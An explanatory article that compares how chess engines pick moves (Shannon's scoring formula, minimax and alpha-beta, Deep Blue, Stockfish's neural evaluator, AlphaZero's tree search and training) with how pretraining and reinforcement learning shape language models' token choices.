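# Choosing a move by its value or by prediction: chess engines compared with reward-trained language models

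## Two imagined chess programs and the terms needed to compare them

A chess program can choose its move in at least two ways. It can estimate how well each legal move will turn out and play the best one, as chess engines have done for decades. Or it can predict which move a strong human player would make in the same position and play that. Garrin McGoldrick's *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (September 2026) applies this contrast to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

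McGoldrick imagines two programs. The first learns from a large database of grandmaster games and, in a new position, predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The second is an idealised engine that has explored every possible game, so it can give the probability of winning from any position, and it chooses the move that leads to the highest probability. McGoldrick calls the first program a *next-move predictor*, a term used here for any system trained to give the probability that some player would make each move. McGoldrick writes that this label would be "strange" for the second program, which selects moves for their results and learns from its own games. A better term for it is *move evaluator*, meaning a system that picks moves by estimating how well each will turn out.

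The exercise was meant to describe what later training does to a language model. Such a model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, and OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives its length as about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through existing text, and at each point the training procedure makes the token that came next a little more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes its own answers to set tasks. Each answer gets a score, and the procedure makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable.

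The score can come from several places. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an answer earns a reward only if an automatic check finds it correct, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares RLVR with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds a version in which a language model grades the answer against written criteria. Leading models now go through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites work on both.

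McGoldrick grants that a model still emits one token after another after RLVR, but the reason a token is probable has changed. Pretraining raised its probability because it appeared in existing text, and RLVR raises it because an answer that contained it earned a reward. Whether that justifies dropping the phrase "next-token predictor" is disputed. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian education blogger, found the argument convincing and retold it as being about "a chess-playing LLM". But neither of the two programs is a language model, and we need separate evidence that what holds for a chess program also holds for a language model.

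The first program is realistic. *Matilda* (2026) describes a family of them, the Maia networks, which predict the moves of human players at different levels of skill. Nobody could build the second, because there are too many possible games to explore. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives more than 10^123 possible sequences. A program that had explored every game would also have little use for probabilities of winning, since each position leads to a fixed win, draw or loss if both sides play perfectly. Probabilities are useful when a program cannot search to the end of the game, or when the players make mistakes. Real engines work with estimates, and they differ considerably in how they produce them.

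### The vocabulary

The terms for comparing these systems come from reinforcement learning. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) applies this framework to chess, treating a *position* as a *state* and a legal *move* as an *action*. A position includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, which castling rights remain and whether a pawn can capture en passant. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that the standard one-line notation for a position does not list earlier moves, so a program that reads nothing else cannot tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which would allow a draw. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual formulation, in which each token is an action whose only effect is to be added to the end of that text.

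A *policy* is a rule or network that gives a probability to each available action in a situation. The probabilities can come from any source, such as imitating human players or training on millions of games that a program played against itself. One program can have two policies. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, has a network that gives each move a probability before looking ahead. After the program searches ahead, the share of visits it made to each move during the search gives a second set of probabilities. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses the difference between the two sets as one sign that a puzzle's solution is counter-intuitive.

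The *value* of a position is the estimated result of the game from there. Programs express it as a score or as an expected result between 0 for a loss and 1 for a win, with a draw at 0.5. The *action-value*, written Q(s,a), is the estimated result after move *a* in position *s*. A program that can value only positions can still compare moves. It tries each legal move, values the resulting position from the opponent's side, and chooses the move that gives the opponent the lowest value.

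Silver and colleagues define the value of a position as the expected outcome when both sides continue with a given policy. The same position can therefore have one value when two club players continue the game and another when two engines do.

*Reward* is the quantity that training is meant to increase. In AlphaGo, the Go program that Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, the reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and zero at every move before the end. The rules of the game determine the reward, but the program has to estimate the value long before the game ends.

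*Search* means examining a tree of possible moves and replies before choosing a move. A *searchless* program chooses without exploring this tree, using either one network evaluation or one for each legal move.

*Elo* ratings measure playing strength. In the tables of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 0.76 per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. For example, on the website Lichess, the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots.

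### Signal, output and picking rule

McGoldrick's two programs differ in three respects at once, and discussions of them often run the three together:

- What is the training signal? The training procedure may compare the network's output with the move a person played, with the result of a game, or with a score from another engine.
- What does the network output? It may give a probability for each move, a value for the position, or a value for each move.
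- How does the program pick its move from that output? It may take the move with the highest number, draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, or feed the numbers into a search.

The imagined predictor learns from people's moves, outputs probabilities and plays the most likely move. The evaluator learns from the results of its own games, outputs values and plays the move with the best value. If the evaluator plays better, comparing the two cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

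Real systems mix the answers, and AlphaGo is an early example. Silver and colleagues first trained a network on 30 million positions from a Go server, raising the probability it gave to the human expert's move. On positions held back from training, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then copied the network, including its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winning side's moves more probable and the losing side's moves less probable. The goal was now to win games "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". The copy still output a probability for each move and, in matches, drew its move at random from those probabilities. It won more than 80% of its games against the original.

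That copy fits neither of McGoldrick's descriptions. It learned from wins, as the evaluator does, but it chose moves without estimating values or comparing outcomes. A language model after reinforcement learning is similar, in that reward has shaped its probabilities but it chooses the next token by drawing from them.

The complete AlphaGo combined move probabilities, a value network and a search, and it played the move that the search had visited most. The search worked better with probabilities from the original predictor of human moves than with those from the stronger copy trained on wins. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on wins concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore used a predictor of human moves as one component of a program that chose by expected result. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google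 DeepMind, similarly describes AlphaGo in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) as narrowing the field to plausible moves and then finding the one most likely to win.

The picking rule can make a large difference to playing strength even when the training stays fixed. Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero in a tournament in three forms. It reached a rating of 1777 using only its move probabilities, 1992 using only its value estimates, and 2470 using a search of 400 simulations that drew on both.

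A network that learns from human games can also do more than predict moves. The model in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* learned from such games by behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce a teacher's moves. It outputs both the probability of each human move and the expected result if play continues in the same human style.

### Three moves in one position

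An invented position makes the effect of the picking rule easy to calculate. Suppose that experts choose among three moves, with these frequencies and expected results:

| Move | How often experts play it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.45 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 |
| C | 10% | 0.70 |

A predictor that takes the likeliest move plays A, which has an expected result of 0.45. One that draws its move from the probabilities has an expected result of 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.49. An evaluator plays C, which has an expected result of 0.70. Both predictors could be perfectly accurate about how often experts play each move and still do worse than the evaluator, because a move's popularity doesn't measure its result.

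Drawing at random beats taking the likeliest move here only because the experts' favourite is the worst of the three. When more popular moves tend to be better, taking the likeliest move beats drawing at random. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an example using an image-generating network that marks its move on a picture of the board. On chess puzzles, the network's most likely move was right more often than a sampled move.

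Now suppose someone trains the predictor further on the results of its games, until it gives A and B 10% each and C 80%. Drawing a move at random from these probabilities then yields 0.655 on average, most of the way to the evaluator's 0.70, although the network still outputs only probabilities. An observer who saw only the move C could not tell whether the program had compared three expected results or past reward had made C probable.

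The evaluator's lead also depends on its estimates being right. If C's true expectation is 0.40 rather than 0.70, the evaluator does worse than either predictor. The 0.70 must also hold for whoever plays the rest of the game. C might be a sacrifice that works only with exact play afterwards, with an expectation of 0.70 for an engine but 0.35 for the experts who avoid it. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* distinguishes the value under human play from the value under optimal play, which it approximates with the chess engine Stockfish.

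Go has a famous counterpart to move C. AlphaGo played it as move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis recalls that commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo. Google gives the same odds for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played and which won him that game.

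## How Deep Blue and Stockfish score positions and search ahead

Chess engines have chosen moves by estimated result since long before anyone trained a neural network to play. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described the basic scheme, in which a search procedure looks ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a formula, and works backwards to the best move.

Shannon starts from an ideal formula, f(P), which gives +1 if White can force a win from position P, 0 if the position is a draw and −1 if Black can force a win. A program with such a formula would need to look only one move ahead. Nobody knows one for chess, but the matchstick game Nim has one, and by 1950 someone had built a machine that used it to play perfectly.

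Shannon also considered a "dictionary" listing every possible position with the right move beside it, some of the moves perhaps supplied by a chess master. A program using it would crudely resemble the next-move predictor, since it would look up a move without comparing results. Shannon dismissed the idea as unfeasible because there are roughly 10^43 possible positions.

That left an approximate formula. The one that Shannon offered as an illustration gives each side points and subtracts Black's total from White's:

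| What a side has | Points for each |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weakness in a pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

The king's 200 points outweigh everything else combined, so the program treats checkmate as decisive. If White is a knight ahead, two pawns behind, and has one isolated pawn and six more legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = +1.1, or about one pawn in White's favour.

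Players had settled on these piece values over many games, and Shannon says that such rules have only "a kind of statistical validity". The 0.5 and 0.1 were Shannon's own rough guesses. So this program would also depend on human experience, but through general rules about what makes a position good rather than records of the moves people played.

The formula fails in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula gives White a nine-point lead that disappears on the next move. Shannon therefore wanted the program to apply the formula only after following such sequences to a quiet position.

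### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Looking ahead requires an assumption about the opponent. Shannon assumed that Black would always choose the reply that leaves White with the lowest score, so White should choose the move whose lowest possible score is highest. This rule is called minimax. In the example below, White has two moves and Black has two replies to each. The scores are from White's side.

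| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Y | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax picks move Y. Move X can lead to the highest score in the table, but only if Black makes a mistake. To search deeper, the program applies the same rule at every level, taking the lowest score where Black is to move and the highest where White is.

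White's best choice depends on how Black is assumed to reply. If Black picks one of the two replies at random, X and Y are both worth 0.5 on average. If Black finds the better reply only 40% of the time, X is worth 1.0 and Y 0.6, so White should risk X. Minimax assumes that Black uses the same scores and always finds the better reply. To assume anything else, a program would need a model of its actual opponent.

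*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same answer as minimax while examining fewer positions. Suppose the program examines Y first and finds that it guarantees White a score of 0. It then examines X, starting with the reply that leads to −2. Black can hold White to −2 or less after X, which is worse than Y, so the program skips the reply that leads to +3, since no score there could make X the better move.

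The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it examines X's +3 reply first, it still has to check the other reply, and if it starts with X instead of Y, it skips nothing. With the best possible order, a search with *b* moves in each position and an even depth of *d* half-moves scores 2b^(d/2) − 1 final positions instead of b^d. That is three positions instead of four for the small tree, and 1,799 instead of 810,000 for a search with 30 legal moves in each position and a depth of four half-moves (two by each side). Engine programmers therefore put considerable effort into guessing which moves to try first.

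### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed. It lost 4–2 to Garry Kasparov in 1996. After IBM upgraded it, it won the May 1997 rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, three draws and a loss. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of its designers, credit the success to a chess search engine on a single chip, large-scale parallel computing, search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

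Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors, each connected to 16 custom chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. Each chip could generate legal moves, score positions and run an alpha-beta search. The whole system examined about 200 million positions a second on average. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the chips supplied most of the computing power. When Hsu designed Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, he wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran a thousand times faster.

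Deep Blue's evaluation function followed Shannon's plan but had about 8,000 parts instead of a dozen or so counts. Many applied only to special kinds of position. The designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, such as king safety and control of space in the centre, and added others to cover the known weaknesses of computers. Engineers and chess masters set most of the weights by hand, with some help from the analysis of master games. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped adjust the weights before the rematch.

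The search typically reached six to eight moves ahead, but in some lines it went to twenty or more. These search extensions look deeper where a shallow score is likely to mislead, for example where a player has only one good reply and the consequences are still unfolding. They address the same problem as Shannon's rule about waiting for a quiet position.

Deep Blue clearly belongs with the move evaluators because it chose moves by comparing estimates of how they would turn out. It was not trained by reward, as no procedure adjusted its weights according to whether it won or lost its own games, and no network learned from self-play. Deep Blue therefore shows that a program can choose moves by result without learning from its own games, although McGoldrick's imagined engine did both.

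The 1997 match also illustrates how hard it is to tell from a move how it was chosen. By one later account, a bug near the end of the first game sent Deep Blue into a loop, and it escaped by playing a legal move at random. Kasparov couldn't see a purpose in the move and took it for a sign of superior intelligence.

### Where human moves entered

Deep Blue copied human choices in the opening. Grandmasters prepared an opening book that gave moves for about 4,000 positions, and while a game stayed in the book, Deep Blue could play the prepared move without searching. It also had an "extended book", which summarised about 700,000 grandmaster games. Moves with a good record in those games received a bonus. The search weighed this bonus together with its own scores, so Deep Blue could still choose a different move.

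Programmers can also use human moves earlier, when they set the weights of the evaluation function. The best-documented case is Deep Thought, whose evaluation was a weighted sum of features, like Shannon's, with roughly 100 weights to set. If the team had known the correct scores of many positions, it could have found the weights by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Nobody knew those scores, so in 1988 the team used 868 grandmaster games instead and assumed that the winner of each game had played the best move.

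The tuning program left out the loser's moves and the first few moves of each game. In each remaining position, it used searches three half-moves deep to compare the score after the winner's move with the scores after all the other legal moves. The winner's move was supposed to score highest, so the program raised its target score slightly and lowered the targets for the others. If there were 20 legal moves, it lowered each of the other 19 targets by a nineteenth of the increase, to keep scores from rising overall. It then refitted the weights to the new targets and repeated the process.

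An early version of the tuning made Deep Thought agree with the grandmasters more often, but the program did not play noticeably better. The team then made the correction depend on how badly the evaluation had missed the grandmaster's move. This change made the program play slightly better, which the team measured mostly in tournaments between versions of the program. It also made the program more erratic, because the scores of good and bad moves drifted closer together, and the team had to add another correction to keep them apart. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds of tuning, although agreement with the grandmasters kept rising until 20 to 30 rounds.

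The team concluded that matching grandmasters' moves and playing well were different goals. The later rounds fit that conclusion, but they have other possible explanations. The 868 games were too few to tune so many weights reliably, and the team knew that rarely used features could get misleading weights as a result. The weights were also fitted to searches three half-moves deep, and may not suit the searches of at least nine half-moves that Deep Thought ran in real games.

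The Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* calls this approach *move adaptation* and traces its use in chess to Thomas Nitsche's work in 1982. The page distinguishes this approach from *value adaptation*, which fits the evaluation to known scores or results. Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried Deep Thought's method in 1990 on Chinook, a draughts program, but could not match the weights they had set by hand.

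### Comparison training

At about the same time, Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed a neater way to learn an evaluation from an expert's moves, and tested it on backgammon. His method records which move the expert chose. Each record supplies a set of comparisons, because the chosen move should rank above every alternative. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro argues that this is easier than having an expert give every possible move a number, which would take far too long, and that experts do not think in absolute scores.

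The network receives two positions, *a* and *b*, that could result from the player's move. Its training target is 1 if the expert preferred *a* and 0 if the expert preferred *b*. An ordinary network trained this way might rank *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. Tesauro prevented such inconsistencies by building the network from two identical halves. Each half converts one position to a single number, V(a) or V(b), and the output depends on the difference between them. Swapping the positions reverses the output exactly, and the rankings are always consistent because they follow the order of the numbers.

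After training, one half works alone as an evaluation function. It has learned from human choices, but it outputs a value for each position, and the system picks the move that leads to the best value. A system can therefore learn from the same records as a next-move predictor and still choose moves as an evaluator does.

Adding 10 to every score would leave the differences between scores, and so all the comparisons, unchanged. Training therefore teaches the network which positions the expert would prefer and roughly how clearly, but not which score means an even game. It also doesn't use the results of any games. If the expert consistently misjudges some positions, the network will learn to score the wrong positions highly.

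Tesauro trained the networks on 400 games in which he had played both sides. In the largest and hardest category of positions, the comparison networks picked the expert's move in 65% of test positions, against 58% for an earlier design that scored moves one at a time. Their share of wins also rose, from 59% to 64% against Gammontool, a commercial program, and from an estimated 35% to about 42% against Tesauro. Agreement with the expert and playing results improved together, unlike in the later rounds of Deep Thought's tuning.

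The new network was also much smaller, with about 300 weights instead of 8,000, and its input was a simpler description of the board, so the comparisons may not account for all of the gain. Tesauro later worked on chess too, and the Deep Blue team used a version of comparison training to adjust some of the program's weights, though it set most of them by hand.

### Stockfish and its neural evaluator

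Stockfish, which is free and developed by volunteers, is the strongest engine in this tradition. Its latest version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. It still searches with alpha-beta, but it now scores positions with a neural network instead of a formula.

The change began in 2020 with Stockfish 12, which introduced an *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE, an idea from engines for shogi (Japanese chess). Most chess moves change only one or two pieces, so the network can update its first layer for those pieces instead of recalculating it for the whole board. This makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside a search that visits millions of positions a second. According to the project's FAQ, one evaluation takes less than a millionth of a second.

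According to the Stockfish 12 release notes, experts built the classical evaluation by hand from chess concepts, while the network starts from basic inputs and learns from the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish 12 typically won at least ten times as many game pairs against version 11 as it lost, although the developers had also retuned the rest of the engine to suit the network. Version 16.1 removed the classical evaluation entirely, according to its release announcement.

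Stockfish's network learns mostly from another engine, Leela Chess Zero, which is modelled on AlphaZero and whose own networks learn from self-play. The training recipes for Stockfish 18 used Leela's evaluation data for more than 100 billion positions. For version 19, the Stockfish team reports hundreds of billions of training positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

The training code turns each stored score into an expected result between 0 and 1, and does the same with the new network's score. It can also mix in how the game actually ended:

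target = λ × (expected result from the stored score) + (1 − λ) × (actual result)

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. For example, if λ is 0.75, a stored score that implies an expected result of 0.70 and a game that ended in a draw (0.50) give a target of 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65. Training then reduces the gap between the network's estimate and this target.

Stockfish's network is trained by supervised learning, because every training position comes with a target to reproduce. The network doesn't choose moves during training and receive a reward for them. But the targets come largely from networks that learned from the results of self-play, so Stockfish's network learns indirectly from those results. It also learns by imitation, though it imitates estimates of the game's result rather than choices of move.

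The search has moved further from Shannon's plan than the evaluation has. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the engine searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, and so on. It drops branches that look poor, searches other doubtful ones less deeply, and searches important ones, such as those with checks, more deeply. Unlike alpha-beta pruning alone, these shortcuts can change the result of the search. Stockfish 15.1 discarded more than 90% of moves, and it sometimes missed a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would have found.

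In exchange, Stockfish can look very far ahead. At high depths, each extra half-move multiplied the number of positions Stockfish 15.1 examined by only about 1.5, although a typical position has 20 to 40 legal moves. At that rate, a search to depth 50 takes about 640 million positions. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware.

### From centipawns to chances of winning

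Engines traditionally report scores in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 once meant an advantage worth one pawn. People find it easier to think in chances of winning, and the website Lichess converts one into the other with a formula that simplifies to:

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A score of 0 gives 50%, +100 gives about 59%, and +300 gives about 75%. The curve flattens at the ends, so losing 300 centipawns from an even position lowers the percentage from 50% to about 25%, while falling from +1200 to +900 lowers it only from about 99% to 96.5%. Lichess says it converts scores mainly because the same loss in centipawns can be a disaster in one position and almost irrelevant in another.

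The formula always gives a higher percentage for a higher centipawn score, so an engine that picks the move with the highest score also picks the one with the highest estimated chance of winning, as the evaluator does in McGoldrick's example.

The percentage depends on who is playing. Lichess fitted its curve to games between players rated about 2300. Stockfish uses a different scale, on which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine. That figure counts only wins, so if nearly all the other games are draws, the expected result is about 0.75, compared with the 0.59 that the Lichess formula gives for the same score. Human players often lose an advantage that a strong engine would usually keep.

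### A modern engine on a 1990s computer

Deep Blue's history can suggest that evaluators win mainly by examining more positions. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (2026), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tested this by running modern chess software on a desktop computer from Deep Blue's time, a 200 MHz Pentium Pro with 64 megabytes of memory. He had language models write most of the code, including a version of Stockfish that could run on that machine.

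The adapted Stockfish reached an Elo rating of 2846 at one second per move, 3109 at ten seconds and 3180 at thirty. Carlini could not play enough games at full tournament speed, so he extrapolated from these results. Tripling the thinking time from ten to thirty seconds had added about 70 points, and at that rate the rating would reach about 3350 at six minutes per move. He lowered this to 3300 to allow for diminishing returns. Carlini puts Deep Blue at 2700 and Kasparov at just under 2800, and estimates that Stockfish on the Pentium would have scored about nine points out of ten against Kasparov.

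That estimate is less certain than the measured ratings because it is an extrapolation, and according to the Stockfish FAQ, placing a top engine on the human scale has become almost impossible. Still, the lead is about 500 points, so the estimate could be off by a lot without erasing it.

To separate software from hardware, Carlini also tested Crafty, a competitive engine from 1996:

| Program, at one second per move | Computer | Elo |
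|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern processor | 2614 |
| Crafty with modern search and neural evaluation | Pentium Pro | 2718 |

The faster computer added 615 points to the old program, and modern methods added about 720 on the old computer. Carlini therefore credits software with 720 of the 1,335 points gained. The first two ratings have margins of error of 90 points or more, so the tests show that software matters at least roughly as much as hardware but don't firmly establish which matters more. The result was clearer in a direct match of 100 games, where the adapted Stockfish on the Pentium Pro won 78, drew 17 and lost 5 against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware.

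Software and hardware are also harder to separate than they seem. The neural evaluator counts as software here, and the old machine can run it, but the computers of 1996 could not have come close to training such a network on billions of positions. Some of the work that Deep Blue's chips did during a game now happens beforehand, when the network learns which positions are good.

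## How AlphaZero learns values and move preferences from its own games

Leela Chess Zero, the engine that supplies most of Stockfish's training targets, follows the design of AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours from the rules and its own games. Earlier chess programs had also learned evaluations through self-play, and one, Giraffe, played at about the level of an international master. But those programs kept alpha-beta search with many hand-built extensions. AlphaZero uses a different search and also learns which moves to examine.

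AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and the seven positions before it as input. It outputs a probability P for each legal move and a value v, the expected result for the player to move. AlphaZero counts a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, so an expected result of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.40 on AlphaZero's scale.

### One simulation at a time

AlphaZero chooses its moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Older programs of this kind valued a position by playing many quick games from it to the end and averaging the results. AlphaZero uses the network's v instead. It grows a tree of positions, and for every move in the tree it records P, the number of visits so far, and Q, the average value of the positions it has reached through that move. Each pass through the tree, known as a simulation, has four steps:

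1. Selection: starting from the position on the board, the program follows the move with the highest selection score, then the reply with the highest score, and so on until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree, with every legal move at zero visits.
3. Evaluation: the network reads the new position once and produces v for the position and P for each of its moves.
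4. Backing up: the program goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move and includes v in each move's average. It reverses the sign of v at every other level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the selection score for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor:

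score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

The total counts the visits to all the moves in that position. The second part of the score is a bonus for moves with a high P and few visits, and the constant c sets the size of the bonus. Early in a search, the bonus steers the program towards moves the network rates as probable. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and Q determines the choice. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes this rule as still the default in the AlphaZero family.

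The three invented moves A, B and C can show the rule at work. Let the experts' frequencies serve as P and the expected results as Q, on the scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the program has visited the moves 6, 3 and 1 times. With c = 1, the scores are:

| Move | P | Q | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.6 × 3.16 / 7 = 0.27 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.3 × 3.16 / 4 = 0.24 | 0.74 |
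| C | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.1 × 3.16 / 2 = 0.16 | 0.86 |

The program searches C next. In a real search, the new evaluation would change C's average. If all three averages stayed where they are, the rule would distribute the visits roughly as follows:

| Total visits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| 800 | 8% | 5% | 87% |

C soon gets most of the visits, although P gave it a probability of only 10%. The network's preferences still affect the counts after 800 visits, so A has more visits than B despite its lower expected result.

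In a match, AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest Q. Silver and colleagues explain that visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. One mistaken evaluation can give a move with a single visit a high average, but a move can collect hundreds of visits only if its average stays high. When the most-visited move was not the one with the highest Q, the match version of AlphaGo searched longer.

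AlphaZero also uses averaging in place of minimax. Suppose a move allows two replies, which lead to scores of +3 and −2 for the player who made it. Minimax gives the move −2 at once. AlphaZero's average is 0.5 if it has visited both replies equally often. But AlphaZero selects replies that are good for the opponent, and when nine in ten visits have gone to the stronger reply, the average is −1.5. With more search it gets closer to −2.

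Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out over many positions, while minimax carries the largest errors to the root of the tree. This may help explain AlphaZero's success, but Stockfish's later development shows that alpha-beta can also work very well with a neural evaluator.

### Training on results and visit counts

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights. In each training game, the program plays both sides and runs 800 simulations per move, which takes about 40 milliseconds. It then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the number of times the search visited that move. It also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities, P, at the start of each search. Both steps vary the games and lead the program to sometimes try moves to which the network gives a low probability.

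When the game ends, the program has two training targets for each position. One is π, the share of visits that each move received. The other is z, the result of the game for the player who was to move. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term fits the value output to game results. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises v for that position. The second term fits the move probabilities to the visit shares. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for A, B and C, and visit shares of 8%, 5% and 87%, this term is about 2.10. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.47, if the probabilities matched the visit shares. The third term discourages large weights, and its c is a different constant from the one in the selection score.

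AlphaZero therefore contains a next-move predictor, which predicts the moves AlphaZero itself chooses after searching with 800 simulations. The search plays better than the network alone, so learning to predict its moves improves the network. Searching with the improved network produces still stronger play, which the network learns to predict in the next round of training. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because it takes in one set of move probabilities and usually produces a better one.

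The same policy term can train a network to copy people if π comes from their moves. For a comparison with AlphaGo Zero, the team trained a network of the same design on human games, setting π to 1 for the move the person played and 0 for every other move.

Training moves P towards the visit shares from a game even if AlphaZero loses it. The result affects P only indirectly. A loss lowers v for the positions that AlphaZero passed through, so later searches give fewer visits to the moves that lead there, and training then moves P towards those new visit shares.

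AlphaGo's reward-trained network learned more directly from results than AlphaZero does. Its training changed the weights in proportion to z × (the gradient of log P), where z is the game's result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and P is the probability the network gave the move played. A loss therefore made even the good moves in that game less probable, and only the average over many games separated good moves from bad. AlphaZero's search compares the moves within each position, so a good move can gain probability even in a lost game.

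AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess against itself, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish 8 at one second per move. In a match of 100 games at one minute per move, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million.

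The match showed that a program can reach this level without any human games. Because it compared two complete systems on different hardware, and Stockfish 8 still used a hand-built evaluation, we cannot tell whether the network, the search or the processors were responsible for the result. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

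AlphaZero's chess resembled human chess in some ways, even though it trained without human games. During training, it discovered and frequently played all 12 of the openings that people play most often in a large online database. Any strong player can be expected to agree with people on some moves, since people choose many of their moves because they work.

### A penalty for leaving the network's preferences

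The selection rule began as a hand-designed formula. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The visit shares come close to the set of probabilities y that maximises:

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

The first part is the average value of a move drawn from y. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's probabilities P. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, here equal to Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)). It is zero if y and P are the same. The weight of the penalty depends on the number of simulations N and the number of available moves:

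λ = c√N / (N + number of moves)

The connection is easier to see if each move is counted as having one extra visit, which makes its share of the visits (1 + its visits)/(N + number of moves). The selection score then equals Q + λ × P/(visit share), so a move's bonus is large when its share is small compared with P. Grill and colleagues proved that the rule always selects the move that would raise the objective fastest if visits could increase in tiny steps.

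In the example with ten visits, λ is about 0.24, and the best probabilities are roughly 44% for A, 26% for B and 30% for C. The actual shares, counting one extra visit for each move, are 54% for A, 31% for B and 15% for C. Only C is below its best share, and the rule picks C. After 800 visits, λ is about 0.035 and the penalty matters much less.

The exact solution has a simple form:

y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a))

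Here α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting these probabilities back into the selection score gives Q + (α − Q) = α for every move. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) interprets the solution as the policy that makes all the scores equal. The search approaches equal scores by repeatedly visiting the move with the highest score, which lowers that move's bonus.

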